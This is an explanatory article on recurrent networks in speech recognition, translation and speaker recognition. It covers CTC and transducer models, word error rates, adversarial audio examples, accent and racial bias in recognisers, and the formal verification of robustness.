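# Recurrent neural networks in speech, translation, summarisation and medicine, and the case for verifying them

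## What is a recurrent network, and what does verifying one mean?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its previous state back in as input. The sequence can be the sound of a spoken sentence, the words of a document or a patient's hourly blood pressure. In the 2010s engineers built RNNs into speech recognisers, translation services, summarisers and programs that predict diagnoses from hospital records. Formal verification means proving, by computation, that a system meets a precisely stated requirement for every input in some set, not just the inputs someone has tested. The first general method for verifying RNNs appeared around 2019. Papers in this small field tend to open by arguing that people use neural networks where errors are costly, so somebody ought to prove that the networks are reliable.

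### The recurrent update

A feed-forward network, the simplest kind, takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function and repeats this layer by layer until an answer comes out. Earlier inputs have no influence on later ones. An RNN adds a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that it carries from one time step to the next. If $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the hidden state after that step, the basic update is

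$$h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b).$$

Training fixes the weight matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$, and the network uses the same ones at every step. The function $f$ is usually tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, or ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A further layer turns the hidden state into an output. One can keep the output of every step, so that ten inputs give ten outputs, or keep only the last one as the result for the whole sequence (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*, lecture notes). A spam filter that reads an email word by word keeps only the last output.

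One neuron is enough to see the mechanism. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use a toy network whose whole update is $h_t = \max(0,\, h_{t-1} + x_t)$, with the state starting at 0 and the output equal to the state. Here it runs on four inputs:

| Step | Input | State before | Sum | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
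| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

At step 3 the input −1 produces the output 1 because the state was already 2. At the start of a sequence, the same input would produce 0. The network's output for −1 therefore depends on the inputs that came before it. At step 4 the sum is negative, so ReLU returns the state to its initial value of 0, and the first four inputs can no longer affect later outputs. Dependence on earlier inputs makes RNNs useful for speech and text, but also harder to check than feed-forward networks.

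### Gates: the LSTM and the GRU

Plain RNNs are hard to train on long sequences. Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the error. Linking an error at step 100 to an input at step 1 requires multiplying roughly one factor per step. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to less than 0.00003, so the signal vanishes, while a hundred factors of 1.1 multiply to more than 13,000. Sepp Hochreiter described the problem in a 1991 thesis that few people noticed because it was in German, according to the chapter *Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM)* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. In 1997 he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the remedy that lasted, the long short-term memory network (LSTM).

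An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step: the hidden state $h_t$, which other layers see, and a cell state $c_t$, which stays internal. Three gates control the traffic between them. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden state using the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
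$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

The same ingredients, with tanh in place of the sigmoid, give a candidate for new content, and the gates then do their work by multiplication, entry by entry (the symbol $\odot$):

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

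The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result is passed to the rest of the network. For example, if one entry of the cell state is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −1, the new cell state is 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.3. With an output gate of 0.8, the hidden state is 0.8 × tanh(1.3), or about 0.69. If the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, the cell state passes through any number of steps unchanged, and the gradient along that path neither vanishes nor explodes. An output gate near 0 can keep a stored value almost entirely out of the hidden state for many steps, and the value can then enter the hidden state in a single step when the gate opens.

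According to the textbook, LSTMs were the dominant models for sequences from 2011 until transformers began to replace them in 2017. Their gates make proofs harder because they multiply pairs of quantities that both change with the input. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify these products as the central difficulty in verifying an LSTM.

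The gated recurrent unit (GRU), introduced in 2014, is a simpler alternative to the LSTM, with one hidden state and two gates. The update gate $z_t$ replaces the LSTM's input and forget gates, giving $h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$. The reset gate can drop the old state from the calculation of the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$. Dive into Deep Learning's *Gated Recurrent Units (GRU)* notes that a GRU often performs about as well as an LSTM and runs faster. Either kind can also run over a sequence in both directions, so that the output at each word depends on the words before and after it. Bidirectional networks became standard for labelling words in text, but they can't be used where an answer is needed before the sequence ends.

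### Encoders, decoders and attention

Translation turns one sequence into another of a different length, and in 2014 two research groups did this with a pair of RNNs. The first, the *encoder*, processes the source sentence and ends in a final state. The second, the *decoder*, starts from that state and writes the output one word at a time, taking each word it has written as input for the next. The encoder's final state is a vector of fixed size, so everything the decoder can use about the source has to fit into it.

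How tight this bottleneck is can be measured. Dive into Deep Learning's *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* describes an experiment in which a GRU encoder and decoder learn to write random strings of letters backwards. There are sixteen possible letters and each is independent of the others, so no letter helps in guessing the next. After 1,000 training steps the share of letters the decoder got right was roughly as follows, where blind guessing would score 6%:

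| Numbers in the state | 8 letters | 16 letters | 32 letters | 64 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99% | 74% | 41% | 27% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | 80% | 51% |

In raw storage, 64 ordinary floating-point numbers have room for 512 such letters. The trained network lost a quarter of them at sixteen.

*Attention* removes the bottleneck by letting the decoder draw on every state the encoder produced, and not just the last. In the now usual form, each position in a sequence supplies three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first, a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the result is the weighted average of the values. With the vectors stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ for the length of a key,

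$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V.$$

At first researchers added attention to RNNs. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the *transformer*, which uses attention without recurrence. It has an encoder and a decoder, each a stack of six layers in the original, and carries no hidden state from word to word. Because attention alone does not account for word order, the transformer adds a numerical code for each position to the input. Attention connects any two words in one operation, whereas in an RNN information from the first word must persist through 99 updates to reach the hundredth. Training is also much faster on parallel hardware, because a transformer layer can process all positions of a known sentence at once, while an RNN must finish each step before it starts the next.

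When writing output, however, both designs must produce one word at a time. A transformer decoder compares each new word with all the words it has already written, so the work grows with the square of the length. A hundred-word output takes about 5,000 comparisons in each layer. The decoder also stores keys and values for every word. A recurrent decoder makes one fixed-size update per word and stores one state. *Finetuning Pretrained Transformers into RNNs* (2021) describes the difference as quadratic versus linear time, and growing versus constant memory. *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization* (2025) makes the same comparison per word, but notes that transformers produce the first word faster because they process the prompt in parallel.

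This growth matters less for single sentences. Vaswani and colleagues note that a self-attention layer needs fewer operations than a recurrent one whenever the sentence has fewer words than the layer's vectors have entries, and typical figures are 30 words and 512 entries. Much of the saving on short outputs comes instead from the simplicity of a stripped-down recurrent decoder. The lightest ones in translation use just two matrix multiplications per layer for each output word. Such savings led Google to use a *hybrid model* for its translation service, with a transformer encoder and a recurrent decoder that Google Research's *Recent Advances in Google Translate* calls "much faster at inference time".

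### What a verifier proves

Programmers can often say exactly what a program should do, such as sort a list or never divide by zero. But nobody can define mathematically which recordings contain the word "stop". Bollig makes the same point about pictures of dogs and cats, and adds that if such a definition existed, the network would hardly be needed. Verification therefore starts from a narrower requirement called a *property*, a precise statement about inputs and outputs that the network should satisfy. For example, a property might require that a loan decision stay the same when only the applicant's gender changes, or that a small network give the same answers as a larger one it is meant to replace.

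The property that dominates work on RNNs concerns *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has changed slightly on purpose so that the network gives a wrong output. *Local robustness* rules them out around one given input. Take a recording $x$, with entries $x_{t,j}$ at each time step $t$, and a *perturbation radius* $\varepsilon$, the largest change the property allows. The network $N$ is locally robust at $x$ if

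$$N(x') = N(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } |x'_{t,j} - x_{t,j}| \le \varepsilon \text{ at all } t \text{ and } j.$$

Under this definition, a network can be locally robust at a recording it transcribes wrongly, as long as it makes the same mistake on every slight variation of that recording. Local robustness also covers only one recording at a time, so researchers report a *certified share*, the percentage of test inputs at which a verifier proved robustness. Each proof is exact, but the percentage is a statistic from a sample and applies to new recordings only as far as they resemble the test set.

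Testing checks chosen inputs one by one. It can find an input on which a network fails, but a thousand successes don't guarantee that the network will succeed on the next input. Trying every input is impractical. The speaker recognition networks that Jacoby and colleagues trained take 40 numbers per time step, and trying only the two extremes of each number's permitted range would already give about 1.1 trillion combinations for a single step. Attack algorithms search for failures far more efficiently than random testing, but when an attack finds none, either there are none or the attack missed them. A verifier calculates with the whole set of permitted inputs at once, including all the values between the extremes.

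Jacoby and colleagues write a verification query in four parts, $\langle P, N, Q, T_{\max} \rangle$: a condition $P$ on the inputs, the network $N$, a *forbidden* output $Q$ and a number of time steps $T_{\max}$. The verifier looks for an input sequence that satisfies $P$ and leads to $Q$ within $T_{\max}$ steps. If it proves that none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. If it finds one, the query is satisfiable and the sequence is a counterexample.

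If the one-neuron network runs for five steps on inputs between −3 and 3, and outputs of 16 or more are forbidden, the query is unsatisfiable because five inputs can add at most 15. If outputs of 15 or more are forbidden instead, the sequence 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 is a counterexample. Local robustness can be written as the same kind of query, where $P$ keeps each entry within $\varepsilon$ of the original and $Q$ holds when some other answer scores at least as high as the original one.

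A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if it always settles the question given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound. Lin and colleagues divide existing tools into exact methods, which compute precisely what a network can output but become very slow as it grows, and approximate methods, which scale better. Approximate methods use *over-approximation*, calculating a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly others. If this larger set contains no forbidden outputs, the network cannot produce any either, so the proof is sound. If the set does contain forbidden outputs, either the network can produce them or the approximation is too loose, and the verifier cannot determine which. The method of Jacoby and colleagues is approximate.

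The fourth part of the query limits the number of time steps because the question can be undecidable without a limit. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every RNN of a simple type with a ReLU state, whether there is an input sequence, of any length, that makes the output reach one half. The proof shows that such RNNs can imitate probabilistic automata, machines that move between states at random, for which the corresponding question was already known to be undecidable. With a fixed number of steps and ReLU functions, the question becomes decidable, because one can copy the network once per step and treat the copies as a single feed-forward network. Answering it may still take too long in practice, since the problem is NP-complete even for simple feed-forward networks, and exact solvers can need time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

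### The case for verifying recurrent networks

Jacoby and colleagues write that memory makes RNNs particularly suited to tasks that involve context, such as machine translation, health applications and speaker recognition. But they warn that RNNs "may react in highly undesirable ways to certain inputs", and cite adversarial examples as evidence. They therefore see a need for formal verification, so that people can deploy RNNs reliably in safety-critical settings.

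Each of the three uses has a citation, and the one for translation is wrong. It cites the paper on BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe BERT's architecture as a "multi-layer bidirectional Transformer encoder", so it has no recurrence. They tested it on eleven language-understanding tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, none of them translation. Their results do include an RNN as a baseline. On GLUE, a collection of such tasks, a system built on a bidirectional LSTM averaged 71.0 and the larger BERT model averaged 82.1. The health and speaker-recognition citations are to papers that do use RNNs: Lipton and colleagues' *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) and a 2017 paper by Wan and colleagues on checking a speaker's identity.

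However, both use LSTMs, and Jacoby and colleagues present a verification method that handles only plain RNNs, leaving LSTMs and GRUs for future work. Their tool could not have checked any of the three systems they cite. This does limited damage to the argument, because Google's 2016 recurrent translation model would have been a sound citation for translation, and later verifiers do cover LSTMs.

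The argument has changed little since. Five years later, Lin and colleagues again start with settings that have "low fault tolerance", giving obstacle detection for self-driving cars and diagnosis from medical images as examples. Recurrent networks are not typically used for either task, and the experiments in the paper were on image classification, speech recognition and sentiment analysis.

The argument depends on the assumptions that an RNN does the critical job and that a property can describe the errors that hurt people. Local robustness concerns inputs very close to a known one. If a translation system does its worst damage on ordinary sentences that nobody has tampered with, it could be proved locally robust on every test sentence and still do the same damage.

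## How is speech recognition built on recurrent networks, and where does it fail?

A speech recogniser has to turn a long series of measurements into a short series of letters. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes Mozilla's open-source system DeepSpeech, which splits each second of sound into 50 slices called frames and passes them one by one to an LSTM. If someone takes half a second to say "stop", the network receives 25 frames and should produce four letters. Nothing in the recording marks where the sound of one letter ends and the next begins, and the same word fills more frames when spoken slowly.

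Matching frames to letters is called the alignment problem. An RNN that gives one output per frame could learn to label every frame, but someone would first have to mark which frames of each training recording belong to which sound. In *Connectionist temporal classification*, Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006) give this need for pre-segmented data as a reason RNNs had seen limited use in such tasks. Recognisers still use the solution proposed in that paper and a second one that Alex Graves published in 2012.

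### Connectionist temporal classification

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) adds a blank symbol, written ∅ here, to the alphabet to mean "no letter". At every frame, the network gives a probability to each letter and to the blank. Picking one symbol per frame produces an *alignment*, which CTC turns into text by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks. The alignment "a a b ∅ ∅ b" becomes "abb"; the blanks keep the two b's from merging.

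Several alignments can give the same text. The probability of a text $y$ for a recording $x$ is the sum over all of them, and the probability of each alignment $\pi$ is the product of its symbols' probabilities across the $T$ frames:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \text{ that reduce to } y} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\pi_t \mid x)$$

Suppose a three-frame recording of the word "at" leads the network to these probabilities:

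| Frame | a | t | ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Five alignments reduce to "at": "a a t" (0.108), "a t t" (0.144), "a t ∅" (0.072), "a ∅ t" (0.108) and "∅ a t" (0.054). Their probabilities add up to 0.486. Training adjusts the weights to raise this total for the correct transcript, whichever alignments contribute to it. The network can therefore learn from a recording and its text, without timing marks. A real sentence has too many alignments to list, but an algorithm that reuses partial sums finds the total quickly.

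Multiplying the frame probabilities assumes that, once the sound is known, the symbol at one frame has no bearing on the symbol at another, but the letters in a word depend on each other. If a network is evenly split between "there" and "their", independent choices for the last two letters make the non-word "theie" as likely as either real word. Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) found in *Deep Speech* that their CTC network wrote plausible misspellings such as "bostin" for "boston". They corrected these with a separate language model, built from 220 million phrases, which estimates which word sequences are likely.

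### The recurrent transducer

Graves (2012), in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, kept the blank but let each new symbol depend on the text written so far. The resulting model, the recurrent transducer, has three parts. An encoder processes the audio and produces a vector $f_t$ for each frame. A *prediction network*, which is itself an RNN, takes in the labels already written (letters or fragments of words) and produces a vector $g_u$ after $u$ of them. A *joint network* combines the two vectors into a probability for every possible next symbol $k$. In the original version it simply adds them and normalises:

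$$P(k \mid t, u) = \frac{\exp(f_t^k + g_u^k)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(f_t^{k'} + g_u^{k'})}$$

Recognition starts at the first frame with an empty transcript. If the next symbol is a label, the model adds it to the transcript, the prediction network advances one step, and the model stays at the same frame. If it is the blank, the model moves to the next frame and the prediction network keeps its state. A blank at the last frame ends the transcript. The model can output several labels at one frame, whereas CTC cannot output more labels than there are frames.

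With three frames and two labels, every alignment contains three blanks, one for leaving each frame, and the last symbol has to be a blank. This leaves four positions for the two labels, whose order is fixed, so there are $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ alignments. For the word "at" they are:

| Frame at which the model writes "a" | Frame at which it writes "t" | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a t ∅ ∅ ∅ |
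| 1 | 2 | a ∅ t ∅ ∅ |
| 1 | 3 | a ∅ ∅ t ∅ |
| 2 | 2 | ∅ a t ∅ ∅ |
| 2 | 3 | ∅ a ∅ t ∅ |
| 3 | 3 | ∅ ∅ a t ∅ |

Training again raises the total probability of all the alignments. If the blank had probability 0.5 and the correct next label 0.3 at every point, each alignment would have probability 0.5³ × 0.3² = 0.01125, and the word's six alignments would add up to 0.0675.

For $T$ frames and $U$ labels the number of alignments is $\binom{T+U-1}{U}$. Three seconds of audio at one frame every 30 milliseconds, with 20 labels, allow about 2.5 × 10²² of them. Graves computes the sum without listing them. Let $\alpha(t,u)$ be the probability that the model reaches frame $t$ with the first $u$ labels written. It can get there by a blank from the previous frame or by writing label $y_u$ at the current one, so

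$$\alpha(t,u) = \alpha(t-1,u)\,P(\varnothing \mid t-1,u) + \alpha(t,u-1)\,P(y_u \mid t,u-1).$$

The three-second example has 2,100 such values, starting from $\alpha(1,0)=1$. The probability of the whole transcript is the last value times the probability of the closing blank.

The transducer suits live transcription because it can write text while the audio is still arriving. This requires an encoder that runs only forwards, but Graves used a bidirectional one.

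### Recognisers on servers and phones

The usual measure of a recogniser is the *word error rate* (WER). One compares the machine's transcript with a human's and counts the words the machine substituted ($S$), deleted ($D$) and inserted ($I$), then divides by the number of words $N$ in the human transcript:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Word error rate (WER) counts all word errors equally, however much they change the meaning. If a doctor dictates "take fifteen milligrams at night" and the machine writes "take fifty milligrams at night", the WER is 20%. Leaving out "at" would also give 20%.

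Deep Speech, built by Hannun and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, has five hidden layers, and only the fourth is recurrent. That layer runs in both directions and uses no LSTM gates, because they would have added computation at every step. Mozilla's later version does use an LSTM. On a standard test of telephone conversations, the system had a WER of 16.0%, the best published result at the time. On the team's own noisy recordings, its WER was 19.1%, compared with 30.5% for the best commercial system they tried. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) extended the approach to Mandarin and ran on a server that processed many users' requests in batches.

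Deep Speech's recurrent layer uses a ReLU capped at 20, one of the simpler functions for a verifier to handle, but the network's size is an obstacle. Copied once per time step, the network has almost 5 billion connections for a typical utterance, while the proofs obtained so far concern far smaller networks that recognise single spoken words. A proof about the network alone also would not establish what the final transcript will be, because the transcript comes from a search that weighs the network's probabilities against the language model.

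Google's researchers wanted a recogniser that could run entirely on a phone, without sending audio to a server. He, Sainath and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming End-to-end Speech Recognition For Mobile Devices*, built a transducer with eight forward LSTM layers in the encoder and two in the prediction network, and trained it on 35 million utterances. They compared it with a CTC system of similar size that needed a pronunciation dictionary and separate language models. The test recordings were about 15,000 voice searches and 16,000 dictated utterances:

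| | Transducer | CTC system |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 120 MB | 130 MB |
| WER, voice search | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| WER, dictation | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Processing time per second of audio | 0.51 s | 0.86 s |

The processing times are 90th percentiles, so nine in ten utterances ran at least that fast. To reach these speeds, He and colleagues rounded the weights from 32 bits to 8. The unrounded transducer made slightly fewer errors (7.0% on voice search) but took 1.43 seconds to process each second of audio, too slow to keep up with a speaker. A proof about the unrounded network would not automatically apply to the rounded one that ran on the phone.

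Ordinary testing showed that an early version of the transducer transcribed numbers poorly. When a user said "call two double three four", it wrote "2 double 3 4" instead of 2334. Its WER was 6.8% on voice search but 22.8% on a set of computer-spoken numbers. The older CTC system had hand-written rules for numbers, whereas the transducer had to learn from examples, and its training data contained too few. Adding 5 million synthetic utterances containing numbers to the training data cut the WER on the number set to 4.3%.

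### What runs in 2026

Attention-based encoders have since replaced recurrent ones. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) maintain the *Open ASR Leaderboard*, a public comparison that covered 86 recognisers by 27 March 2026. Its most accurate open models pair a Conformer encoder, which combines attention with filters over neighbouring frames, with a transformer decoder or a full language model. None of these parts is recurrent. All eight open models that use a transducer also have Conformer-type encoders. CTC is also still used, although its inventors designed it for recurrent networks, because it only needs one set of probabilities per frame and any encoder can supply them.

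The table gives results on short English recordings. Speed is the number of seconds of audio each system transcribes per second, with all systems running on the same type of graphics processor.

| System | Average WER | Speed | Recurrent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% | 525 | none |
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 5.47% | not given | not disclosed |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 418 | none |
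| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.32% | 3,330 | LSTM prediction network |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 146 | none |

Newer models have since beaten the leader by small margins. Closed commercial systems had the lowest error rates on long English recordings and on other European languages, but the leaderboard does not list their architectures, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether these systems contain an RNN.

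Parakeet is a family of open recognisers from the chip maker NVIDIA. It uses a variant of the transducer that predicts, along with each label, how many frames to skip. This helps to explain its speed, which at the rate in the table is about a second for an hour of audio. The English-only version ranked tenth for accuracy, the highest of any transducer. The LSTM is easy to miss because NVIDIA's own description mentions only the type of decoder. *Parakeet-TDT-0.6B*, the documentation of a conversion for Apple devices, lists the parts of version 3, including a prediction network that is a two-layer LSTM with 640 numbers in each layer's hidden state.

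Two such layers contain roughly 6.6 million weights, calculated from the LSTM equations. *parakeet tdt 0.6b v3*, the page for a compressed version of the model, lists 627 million for the whole model, so the LSTM accounts for about 1% of it. By contrast, Google's 2018 recogniser was almost entirely recurrent.

The recurrent part looks most secure in live transcription. NVIDIA's *What is the best open-source streaming speech recognition model* (2026) recommends Nemotron 3 and 3.5 for this task. This is a vendor's advice about its own products, but it shows what NVIDIA was offering customers in July 2026. The documentation of another conversion, *Nemotron-3.5-ASR-Streaming-0.6B GGUF*, lists 24 Conformer blocks followed by a transducer decoder with a two-layer LSTM.

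In these models, the audio goes through the attention layers, and the LSTM receives only the labels already output. To prove that a small change in the sound does not change the transcript, a verifier would have to handle all 24 blocks as well as the LSTM. A method for RNNs covers only the LSTM, which is the smaller part.

### Deliberate errors

Carlini and Wagner tested whether slight changes to a recording could make DeepSpeech transcribe it as a sentence of their choosing. They took 100 recordings from a public collection of speech, picked ten wrong transcripts at random for each, and made the system output the chosen transcript exactly in all 1,000 cases. On average, the change was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, with a peak about 3% as high. They compare this with the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. They could also make the system transcribe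 classical music as speech, or speech as silence.

Each successful attack is a counterexample to local robustness. For these 100 recordings, the property is false at any perturbation radius at least as large as the change that worked, so no sound verifier could certify them at those radii. The property may still hold at smaller radii. Local robustness is also stricter than a defence against this attack needs to be, because it forbids every change to the transcript. Carlini and Wagner note that changing "sentence" to "sentense" does little to help an adversary.

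The attack was limited in that it required complete knowledge of the network's weights and fed the altered audio to the system as a file, without a loudspeaker or microphone. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, report that people could easily notice the changes in earlier attacks, and that those attacks failed when played over the air. They then made changes that listeners in a study effectively could not hear, again with a 100% success rate on full sentences. They made partial progress on attacks played in a room, with changes that still worked under simulated acoustics.

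Tests with ordinary noise would not reveal this weakness to deliberately chosen changes. NVIDIA's *Parakeet TDT 0.6B V2 (En)* (2025), the description published with the model, reports a WER of 6.05% on clean audio and 11.88% when background noise is as loud as the speech. Noise far louder than Carlini and Wagner's changes therefore added about six errors per hundred words, although the two results come from different systems.

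### Errors on ordinary speech

Speech recognisers can produce bad transcripts even from recordings that nobody has tampered with. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They cut the interviews into snippets averaging 17 seconds and matched 2,141 snippets from each group by snippet length and the speaker's age and gender.

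| | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| WER, average of five systems | 35% | 19% |
| WER, Microsoft (most accurate) | 27% | 15% |
| WER, Apple (least accurate) | 45% | 23% |
| Snippets with an average WER above 50% | 23% | 1.6% |
| WER on identical phrases, average of five systems | 19% | 10% |

The last row compares error rates on 206 short phrases, each said word for word by both a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age. The error rate was still about twice as high for the Black speakers, so vocabulary and grammar cannot explain the gap. The systems' vocabularies also included nearly all the words that either group used. Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the acoustic models, which process the sound, performed worse on African American pronunciation, probably because the companies had trained them on too few recordings of Black speakers.

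The study does not show whether recurrent networks are responsible for this failure, because it tested the five products without examining their internals and does not identify the architecture of their acoustic models. The researchers also had no access to the products' language models, so they used public ones as substitutes.

The study's white speakers also all came from California and its Black speakers from the eastern United States, so region might account for part of the difference. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided this problem by using only long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, who read listed words inside a fixed phrase. Across four commercial systems tested in 2022, the average WER was 20% for African American speakers, 15% for white speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American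 people, and 23% for Mexican American speakers. These figures are rough because each group had only four speakers. The pattern also varied more between products than the researchers suggest, since IBM's system had a WER of 21% for both African American and white speakers.

A newer study, *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, the years in which recurrent encoders disappeared, on eight sets of recordings of accented English. The oldest was Mozilla's DeepSpeech, and the later ones included several versions of Whisper. For each set, the study compared a standard American or British accent with the accent on which the systems did worst. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from a novel. Choosing the worst accent makes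 the gaps larger, but it does not affect whether they shrink over time. The decrease was statistically significant in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those the gap widened again with the latest systems.

Some newer systems were much worse than older ones. On one set of sentences spoken with a Ugandan accent, Meta's 2023 model made 65 more errors per hundred words than the version of Whisper released before it. Developers may not notice such setbacks, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports considered accents. The study shows that large differences between accents persist in systems without a recurrent encoder. It does not show what has happened to the gap for African American speakers, because most of the accents it covers are those of people who learned English as a second language.

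Proving local robustness would not close these gaps. Two people who say the same sentence produce waveforms that differ by far more than 3% of the peak, so a guarantee about tiny changes to one person's recording does not cover the other's. A more useful property would require the same transcript whoever is speaking, but nobody can formally define which recordings contain a given sentence. Researchers found the gaps by testing on recordings of real people.

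The harm from an error depends on how the transcript is used. Koenecke and colleagues point to employers who use speech recognition to evaluate job interviews automatically and to criminal justice agencies that use it to transcribe court proceedings. Doctors use it to dictate medical records, where a wrong dose counts the same as any other error. People with motor impairments may rely on speech to operate a computer, and people with hearing loss may rely on automatic captions. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, examined how well recognisers transcribe Black and white patients talking to home-visit nurses. Errors also affect people when little is at stake. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that failed voice commands left African American users feeling "othered".

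Developers have said little about these risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and corporate disclosures, reports that the five companies did not disclose the disparity that Koenecke and colleagues measured, either before or after the finding. NVIDIA does warn in its description of Parakeet that accuracy varies with accent, but it lists "None" under measures taken against unwanted bias and under life-critical impact.

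## Can a recurrent network be trusted to recognise a speaker?

A speaker recogniser has to respond to the voice whatever the words, whereas a speech recogniser should write the same text whoever is talking. One task is checking a claimed identity, as when a caller gives a name and the bank compares the caller's voice with the one it has stored for that customer. Engineers call this "speaker verification", which is unrelated to verification in the sense of proof. In identification, nobody claims a name, and the system picks the speaker from several candidates, as a device shared by a household might. Diarisation splits a recording into stretches and works out who spoke when, without needing to know anyone's name.

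### From a recording to a score

Jacoby and colleagues list speaker recognition as a use of RNNs and cite Google's system. *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a production system, and its examples include a Google Home device with several users. A small version works on the phrases "OK Google" and "Hey Google", and a larger one on any speech.

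The larger version cuts the sound into frames 25 milliseconds long, with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds. It reduces each frame to 40 numbers, the energies in 40 frequency bands. Three LSTM layers process the frames in order. The system passes the output at the last frame through one more layer of weighted sums and scales the result to length 1. The resulting vector $e$, of 256 numbers, represents the voice. The system splits longer utterances into overlapping windows of 160 frames, about 1.6 seconds each, and averages the windows' vectors.

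A new user records a few utterances, and the average of their vectors becomes the stored voiceprint. For speaker $k$ with $M$ utterances it is

$$c_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e_{km}.$$

To compare a new utterance with a voiceprint, the system takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It then rescales the cosine:

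$$S_k = w \cos(e, c_k) + b$$

Training sets $w$, which must stay positive, and $b$ together with the LSTM's weights. Each training step uses about ten utterances from each of 64 speakers and compares all 640 vectors with all 64 averages. For an utterance by speaker $j$, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$L = -S_j + \log \sum_{k} \exp(S_k).$$

Suppose there are three speakers, with $w = 10$ and $b = -5$, Wan and colleagues' starting values. An utterance's vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the average for its own speaker, 0.5 with the average for a second speaker and 0.1 with the average for a third. The scores are 3, 0 and −4, and the loss is 0.05. If the cosine with the second speaker's average were 0.75 instead, that score would be 2.5 and the loss 0.47. Training would then adjust the weights to move the vector away from that average. During training, the system leaves an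 utterance out of its own speaker's average so that the vector isn't compared partly with itself.

Wan and colleagues also tried a loss that considers only the most similar wrong speaker. It worked better for the two keywords, while the loss above was slightly better for free speech.

### Choosing a threshold

The system accepts a claimed identity if the score reaches a threshold, and somebody has to choose that threshold. Take these invented cosines, from ten attempts by the right person and ten by other people:

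- Right person: 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.77, 0.73, 0.69, 0.64, 0.58, 0.47
- Other people: 0.66, 0.55, 0.49, 0.43, 0.38, 0.33, 0.27, 0.21, 0.14, 0.05

| Threshold | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.56 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

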